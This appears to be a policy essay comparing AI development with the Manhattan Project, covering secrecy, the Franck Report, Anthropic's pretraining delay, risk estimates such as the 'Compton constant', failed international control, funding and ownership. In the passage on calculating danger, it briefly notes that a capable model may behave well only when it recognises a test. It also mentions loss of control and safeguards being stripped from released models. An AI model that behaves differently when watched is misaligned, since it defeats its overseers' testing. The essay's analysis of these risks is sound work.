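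*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports Katja Grace's finding that Szilard's secrecy campaign had at best limited or ambiguous success, though it probably helped prepare the way for later censorship. Ord (2022), also included in the review, is more sceptical of secrecy because Soviet spies got into even Los Alamos. He argues that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they reach powerful AI, because their ideas would leak and close rivals would give them little time to do it. Szilard was keeping results from Germany while he pressed for an American bomb, so he is a precedent only for withholding research from a rival, not for declining to build.

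The Franck Report called for restraint in using the bomb and proposed that the United States first demonstrate it in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June 1945 but did not get to see the secretary of war. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago laboratory, added a covering note pointing out that Franck's group had not mentioned the lives the bomb might save. Within days Oppenheimer's panel took the opposite view to the report. About seventy scientists signed the final version of Szilard's July petition, but Groves held it back until it was too late for President Truman to act on it.

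Rotblat left the project, but he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why, so his example could not influence them. In a 1985 essay he recalled the reasons others had given him for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers.

None of these protests delayed the bomb. The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak in public. They organised, lobbied Congress, and helped to defeat a bill that would have given the army a large role in running atomic energy. Rotblat spent decades bringing together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion article, argues that scientists have considerable influence and a matching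 responsibility. The scientists' lobbying in 1946 supports this claim much better than their protests in 1945 do.

AI researchers already have the freedom to speak that the bomb scientists gained only after Hiroshima. On Democracy Now! in July 2026, the physicist Max Tegmark discussed a letter in which researchers from competing AI companies asked for the means to slow down if they needed to. When a researcher left Anthropic that September over safety fears, dozens of politicians called for new rules within days, according to *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026). Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had no public effect. Despite the attention in 2026, objections from Republican senators stopped that September's AI safety bills.

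### Anthropic's delay

In a small act of restraint, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

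The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks postponing the training run will do little to delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group's model gives a median delay of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The delay is short mainly because research continues in the meantime, so the postponed run can start from better methods. Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

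| Measure | Median delay in the group's model |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout rapid progress | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day waiting period, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months to fully automated AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

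These figures are very uncertain, and they measure only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay is worth more than two or three days. Amodei also held up the main work for safety's sake with competitors close behind, which the leaders of the Manhattan Project never did. But the company made this decision itself and can reverse it. Gibbons compares the heads of frontier companies with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, and worries about leaving so much to single individuals. That worry also applies when they decide to hold back.

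Lifland's larger objection is that no company or country can delay long enough by itself. He thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. He is trying to escape the trust dilemma, and whether the plan's benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends partly on how dangerous the technology is.

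### Calculating the danger

The bomb scientists could use physics to answer one question about extinction. In the summer of 1942, Teller asked whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which is nearly four-fifths nitrogen. If the bomb made the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, each fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread around the world.

It could spread only if the burning air produced energy faster than it lost it. Write *G* for the rate at which a patch of air at some temperature gains energy from fusion, and *L* for the rate at which it loses energy, mostly as radiation. The physicists' safety factor was

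*S* = *L* / *G*

If *S*, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, is above 1 at every temperature, any hot patch of air cools and the reaction stops. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at the temperatures involved, so the physicists assumed a rate that they called extravagant. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the full argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report. Even on those assumptions, *S* fell no lower than about 1.6, and only at more than a hundred billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb then planned could make the air. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

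This calculation contains no probability. The famous odds, which are much less solid than the physics, come from a 1959 interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck. According to a *Guardian* report of May 2025, copied in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, he approved the test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Buck's article, as usually quoted, gives three in a million as the risk at which he would have stopped. Bethe, who had done the first calculations, wrote in 1976 that ignition was impossible, not merely unlikely.

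Tegmark took Compton as his model in 2025. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, introduced the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. Tegmark puts it at 90 per cent and wants every company that is building superintelligence to calculate it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, as PC Gamer reported. He hopes that a figure several companies agreed on would create political pressure for safety rules.

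Other researchers have no comparable reason to trust that figure, or a much lower one. The theorists of 1942 knew which reactions mattered and could calculate an upper limit for the one quantity they had not measured. Nobody can calculate what a model will try to do from how a company trains it, or set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do. Testing helps less than it would in physics, because a capable model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Lifland wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, but accepts that they will have to make contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still so weak.

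The word "constant" is also misleading. Amodei objects to people who imagine AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their systems. This is a fair objection to a single number for all of AI, but a company should still estimate the risk of its own system. Engineers estimate failure rates for reactors and aircraft, whose safety also depends on how people run them, though they have decades of records and understand the parts. Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is a judgement, as is Tegmark's 90 per cent.

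In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. If an AI company published its estimate and its reasoning, outsiders would at least have a chance to find a similar mistake.

### International control

Compton had asked whether one country could safely go ahead with one test. After Hiroshima, the harder problem was how to keep every country from building bombs. In January 1946 the US secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. They turned to a panel of consultants, on which Oppenheimer was the leading physicist, and in March they produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

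The panel did not think inspection would be enough. A country that ran its own uranium plants for electricity could switch them to making bombs, and inspectors would have to guess its intentions. So the panel proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run every dangerous plant. This would make inspection much simpler, because any national uranium mine would break the rules, whatever its purpose. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

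Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they had come to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had changed the plan so that a country that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. His plan put controls before disarmament, which meant the Soviet Union would take the first risk. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, which only the United States had, and work out the controls afterwards.

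The talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments mistrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and expected quite different things from a deal. By the middle of 1946 American officials had given up whatever hope they had of one. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and showed no sign of stopping. A better speech, or even the unaltered Acheson-Lilienthal plan, would probably not have saved the negotiations.

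In 1946 governments could not agree to share control of the atomic bomb, even though the powers had just won a war together, everyone had seen what the bomb did to two cities, and only one country had it. Sceptics conclude that a treaty to hold back superintelligence looks hopeless.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw a different lesson, without denying how badly the episode ended. A government that alone possessed the most powerful weapon made it official policy to offer to give it up, which would have sounded absurd two years earlier. In a passage reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, they name two conditions that help such a proposal get a serious hearing. The technology has to be spectacularly disruptive, and people have to feel that international affairs are in crisis. Hiroshima and the end of the war met both conditions. Zaidi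 and Dafoe warn that AI may not have such a visible effect before governments have to decide. They also found that support for international control was often tenuous or cynical, and that a country can lose part of its lead by trying to cooperate.

One failure in one very unusual year is not enough to show that every such attempt will fail, though the sceptics are right that a hearing is far short of a treaty. The superpowers later reached more limited agreements, backing a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and limiting their own missiles from 1972. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues on why the later agreements were possible. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way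 to make American dominance permanent, but by the 1960s each side could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

They warn that a rival will not think an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. Amodei's plan runs into this difficulty because he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which keep the best chips from China. Beijing may see the offer much as Moscow saw Baruch's. So far the two governments have agreed on much less. Amodei welcomes the steps they took in September 2026 towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

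## Where AI development resembles the bomb project and where it does not

When diplomats argued over the bomb in 1946, everyone knew that it worked. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so a government considering a crash programme must first judge whether money could produce it at all, much as Roosevelt's advisers had to with the bomb in 1941.

### Whether the science is ready

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) tried to work out how anyone could tell when AI research has reached the "runway", their term for the stage at which a crash programme could succeed. By then researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs, and a rich state can finish the remaining engineering in a few years instead of a decade or more.

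A field reaches the runway when its problem has enough "surface area", meaning that the problem divides into many parts that separate teams can work on at once. More money can then produce more progress. A problem with little surface area needs one insight after another from a few very good people, and hiring thousands more does not speed them up.

Levin and Maas think that if the US government had spent 4 per cent of GDP, or even 40 per cent, on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Chadwick had only just discovered the neutron and nobody had discovered fission, so no official could have drawn up a list of jobs to pay for. By 1942 there was such a list, which included separating uranium-235, making plutonium and working out how to shape both metals. The project tried several ways of separating uranium at once because nobody knew which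 would work best.

Martin and Halina had made a similar point in 2019. They listed five differences between AI and the bomb project, the first being that physicists had done the hard scientific work before the project started, whereas nobody understood the principles behind intelligence. They added that the bomb was a well-defined goal. Everyone at Trinity knew the device had worked, but researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI.

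Levin and Maas considered three possibilities. They thought it most likely that the field was approaching the runway but still needed basic discoveries. It might already be on the runway, if developers could reach AGI just by giving existing methods more computing power and data. Or there might never be a runway, because one cheap, unexpected discovery would suddenly turn existing systems into AGI. In that case a crash programme would help little at any stage.

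Their doubts in 2020 rested largely on how people were behaving. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan for AGI, none had billions of dollars a year to spend, and there was no credible rumour of a secret American or Chinese project. The computing used to train GPT-3, the most startling model of that year, cost an estimated $12 million. They calculated that this was less than the combined price of a full load of missiles for one F-35 fighter and its pilot's helmet.

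Those doubts look much weaker now. Developers kept adding computing power and data, and their models now do a day's software work unaided and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Levin and Maas had also suggested signs to watch for, including a laboratory suddenly seeking and attracting far more money, presumably because it had found a way to use it. That has happened on a scale they did not expect. The increase is good evidence that laboratories have found such a way, but not proof, because funders can be wrong. DARPA, for example, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 trying to build what people would now call AGI, having badly misjudged how ready the science was.

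Their other signs are more mixed. Developers can predict fairly well how much extra computing power in training will improve a model's text prediction, and Levin and Maas wanted to see this kind of relationship between spending and results. Developers cannot predict in the same way when a model will match people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Levin and Maas also wanted several approaches to each obstacle, so that one failure would not stop the work. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, complain that private investment leans heavily towards one family of methods, based on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. AI in 2026 looks much more like nuclear physics in 1942 than in 1932, but its engineers have a less definite goal and may have fewer alternatives if their main method stalls.

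This strengthens the case for a national race, since a crash programme could now put money to use. It also makes restraint harder. Levin and Maas expected governments to change their behaviour abruptly once they believed they were on the runway to AGI. They describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each government would reason that its rival could sprint too, and might start its own sprint before it was sure.

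### Money

At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4 per cent of US GDP in a year. Levin and Maas put the equivalent for the US economy of 2020 at about $80 billion. They thought a comparable AI effort would be effectively beyond private companies and possible only for a few of the richest states.

Companies passed that level within six years. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, a total of up to $740 billion, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). The table compares this total with the yearly costs that Levin and Maas collected for other large projects.

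| Project | Approximate spending per year |
|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | $400 million |
| Large Hadron Collider, during construction | $475 million |
| ITER fusion reactor | Just under $2 billion |
| F-35 fighter, over its lifetime | $16 billion |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at peak, scaled to the US economy of 2020 | $80 billion |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, capital spending planned for 2026 | Up to $740 billion |

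US GDP is now roughly $32 trillion a year, so the companies' share is

740 / 32,000 ≈ 2.3%

or nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak. The figure flatters AI, because the companies spend this money all over the world and not all of it is for AI. Amazon, for instance, also builds warehouses. But 0.4 per cent of current GDP is about $128 billion, so the companies would match the bomb project's share if only a little over a sixth of the money went on AI.

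In 2019 Martin and Halina could still list funding as a difference between AI and the Manhattan Project, since no AI project had nearly as much money. They also noted that the wartime money all went to one well-coordinated project. That difference remains, because the four companies compete with each other and many of their new data centres will run existing models for customers instead of training better ones. The arrival of refugees from Europe had given America an unusual number of the world's best physicists by 1942, and the war let the government direct nearly all of them to the same task. Nobody can gather AI researchers in the same way, because they work for rival employers and can leave.

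Private companies can fund frontier AI development, so the case for Aschenbrenner's Project cannot depend on the claim that only a state could afford it. A government could still add coordination, security and legal authority. Private funding is a bigger problem for advocates of restraint, because a president today cannot stop AI development by declining to fund it, whereas Roosevelt could have prevented an American bomb during the war by turning the scientists down in 1941.

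### Ownership

The economic historian Adam Tooze, in *Against historic normalization* (2026), argues that AI differs from the Manhattan Project mainly in its political economy. The bomb project was a model of state-run industrial policy. In his *Financial Times* column of October 2026, he explains that AI grew out of search engines and advertising, and that technology companies first funded it from their own large cash reserves, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive. Tooze contrasts the "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" with the businessmen behind AI, who have enormous conflicts of interest and rely on junk bonds and improvised finance.

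He passes on a remark by his colleague Esteban Actis that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock-market crash. Actis had put it more strongly, writing that the US economy would collapse if the AI boom stopped in 2026, so nobody had any incentive to slow down. "Collapse" is probably too strong. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that much of the AI spending goes on imported goods, which reduces its net contribution to GDP, and imports would also fall if the spending stopped. Investors do not always push for speed. In October 2026, fear that the companies were spending too much helped wipe $1 trillion off the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100.

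Even so, a company that halted its work would have to answer to shareholders and lenders, which Groves did not have to do. Commercial interest also makes warnings harder to believe. Tooze recalls that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke of existential risk and asked for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their market position. When Oppenheimer opposed the hydrogen bomb, his enemies accused him of disloyalty, not of commercial self-interest.

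The contrast is sharpest for the years up to 1945. Tooze himself cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996. Much of that went to private contractors, who tried hard to keep Washington alarmed. Companies therefore also had a stake in continuing the later arms race.

Governments can restrict AI even when private companies own it. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thought it was already too late for governments to monopolise the technology, because the main developers, their intellectual property and the investment were all private. Yet in June 2026 the US government took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants the government to have less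 drastic options. The episode offers advocates of restraint some comfort, because the government stopped the models' use without owning them. It is less clear that a government could sustain such a shutdown for years when so many pensions and loans depend on the companies.

### Secrecy

Groves had an army, remote sites and wartime censorship, but still could not keep the bomb secret. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union's first device was a close copy.

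According to Hatz, Ord expects the key ideas in AI to leak about as fast as the bomb project's did, even under security as tight as at Los Alamos. If Ord is right, a national AI project would gain a shorter lead than its supporters hope for.

AI may be harder to protect than the bomb was. The Soviet Union had the design in 1945 but still needed plutonium, and it took four more years to test a weapon. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough computers to run the model. A rival may not even have to steal the weights if it uses distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can learn from the publicly released models on which American military systems rely. A company can make distillation difficult, but it cannot rule it out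 while it sells access to its models.

The closest equivalent to uranium in AI development is the advanced chip. Hatz describes work by Sastry and colleagues, who see chips as the best point of control because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. They also acknowledge that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation that could help detect them, and that the release of a trained model has no parallel in nuclear history. Someone who steals a model but has few chips can run fewer copies of it, so controlling chips makes theft less useful but does not prevent it.

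All this supports Aschenbrenner's demand for much better security at the laboratories, but it does not follow that the whole field should be secret. Chessen and Martell think that trying to keep knowledge of AGI secret would probably fail and would hold back American research, because the main methods have spread around the world since 2017. Zaidi and Dafoe, again in Hatz's account, warn that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. The bomb project supports these concerns, since Groves's secrecy prevented Szilard's petition from reaching the president, and Stalin still obtained the design.

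### One weapon or a product for everyone

The Manhattan Project made one kind of device for one customer. AI companies sell general-purpose models to the public, and the same model can draft a contract, write software or help someone plan a cyberattack. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this difference is enough reason not to base AI policy on the nuclear comparison.

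AI's wide range of uses is a problem for the idea of a national project. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, but governments have left most of their production in private hands and guard the last few steps, such as the design of a particular bomber. If a model needs much more work before it is useful in war, the state can buy it like electricity and keep the military work secret. But if a superintelligence could plan and carry out a military campaign on request, the model itself would be the weapon, and Aschenbrenner would have good reason to want it under guard. Chessen and Martell reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that wins by existing. They may be right about the next few years, but Aschenbrenner's argument is about systems well beyond AGI.

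Public release also changes who can cause harm. Klyman and Piliero, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), observe that reactors, centrifuges and fuel are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border, and that a state also needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver a bomb. Once a developer openly releases a model, very little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training.

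Gibbons uses the difference to refine the comparison between company heads and the American president. A president who orders a launch could kill millions of people within the hour, whereas any harm from a model that Altman or Amodei releases comes later, when many other people use it maliciously. She notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. A rule requiring two executives to agree to a model's release would be easy to write, but it would be a weaker check than requiring two officials to agree to a launch, because the executives have the same shareholders.

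The power of company heads also weakens the one similarity that Martin and Halina accepted in 2019, that AI researchers would have as little say over the use of their work as the bomb scientists had. This may well be true of most employees. But Oppenheimer could only advise on whether to use the bomb, whereas the head of an AI company can refuse to release a model. This helps advocates of restraint, because someone with misgivings can now act on them.

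### Apollo and the electrical grid

Chessen, a former diplomat now at the RAND Corporation, and Martell, who was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, want a large national programme for AGI modelled on Apollo. Apollo cost a similar share of GDP to the Manhattan Project, but civilians ran it in public, and its guidance and propulsion technology had civilian and military uses. They fear that a secret military project would turn people against AI. They write that nuclear power has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet lost the public's trust partly because people associated it with the bomb. They also think a race to build data centres and power stations would favour China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.

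Their programme would spread AI through the economy, much as agricultural advisers once brought new methods to farmers. It would also fund research into safety and alternatives to the transformer, build up national data and energy supplies, and use diplomacy to keep competition with China from escalating.

These are sensible aims, but they are not much like Apollo's. NASA had one goal and a deadline, and everyone could see when it had succeeded. Apollo was also a race against a rival, though a less frightening race than the one for the bomb. Chessen and Martell want both openness and protection for expensive models against theft. Theft was a smaller difficulty for NASA because nobody could copy a Saturn V rocket the way they can copy a computer file.

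Martin and Halina's suggested comparison, the electrical grid, fits the commercial side of AI better. Private companies built the grid piecemeal, people argued over its form and who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. But a grid cannot copy itself or resist its operators, so someone worried about losing control of a superintelligence will learn little from the comparison.

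### Uses for an imperfect comparison

Every proposed comparison fails in some respect, but Hatz argues that this matters less than critics suppose. In the 43 works she reviewed, she found three uses for nuclear history that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology.

The comparison with the bomb project also supplies concepts for thinking about AI. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction to AI sabotage, and Stafford and colleagues modeled AI competition as a combination of an arms race and a patent race. In the Stafford model, spending more on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

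Many researchers have considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and concluded that inspectors would have great trouble monitoring software that changes quickly and leaves few physical traces. This difficulty led some of them to focus on chips instead. Baker, who studied how nuclear treaties are verified, thinks AI verification could become manageable if governments prepare the methods early and concentrate on hardware.

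Finally, the comparison can make bold proposals respectable. Before the bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report later proposed that states give up a great deal of sovereignty. Anyone now proposing international control of advanced chips can point out that serious people in government once considered something as radical.

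Hatz makes a good case, though her method favours her conclusion. She left out works that discuss the comparison without making recommendations, so her sample leans towards people who had already found a use for it. Many of them also drew on reactor safety rules, liability law or Cold War treaties, and said little about the Manhattan Project. None of the three uses supports the USCC's 2024 recommendation to copy the project. Copying does require the two cases to be alike in the ways that made the original work.

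Tooze's more basic objection is that people turn to history when they are uncertain and usually choose a story whose ending reassures them. In his view, they talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima, and so underestimate how new their situation is. This objection applies less to the scholars Hatz reviews than to politicians, since many of those scholars study failures such as the Baruch Plan. But they have only one such history to learn from, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, and nobody can rerun it to find out which features mattered.
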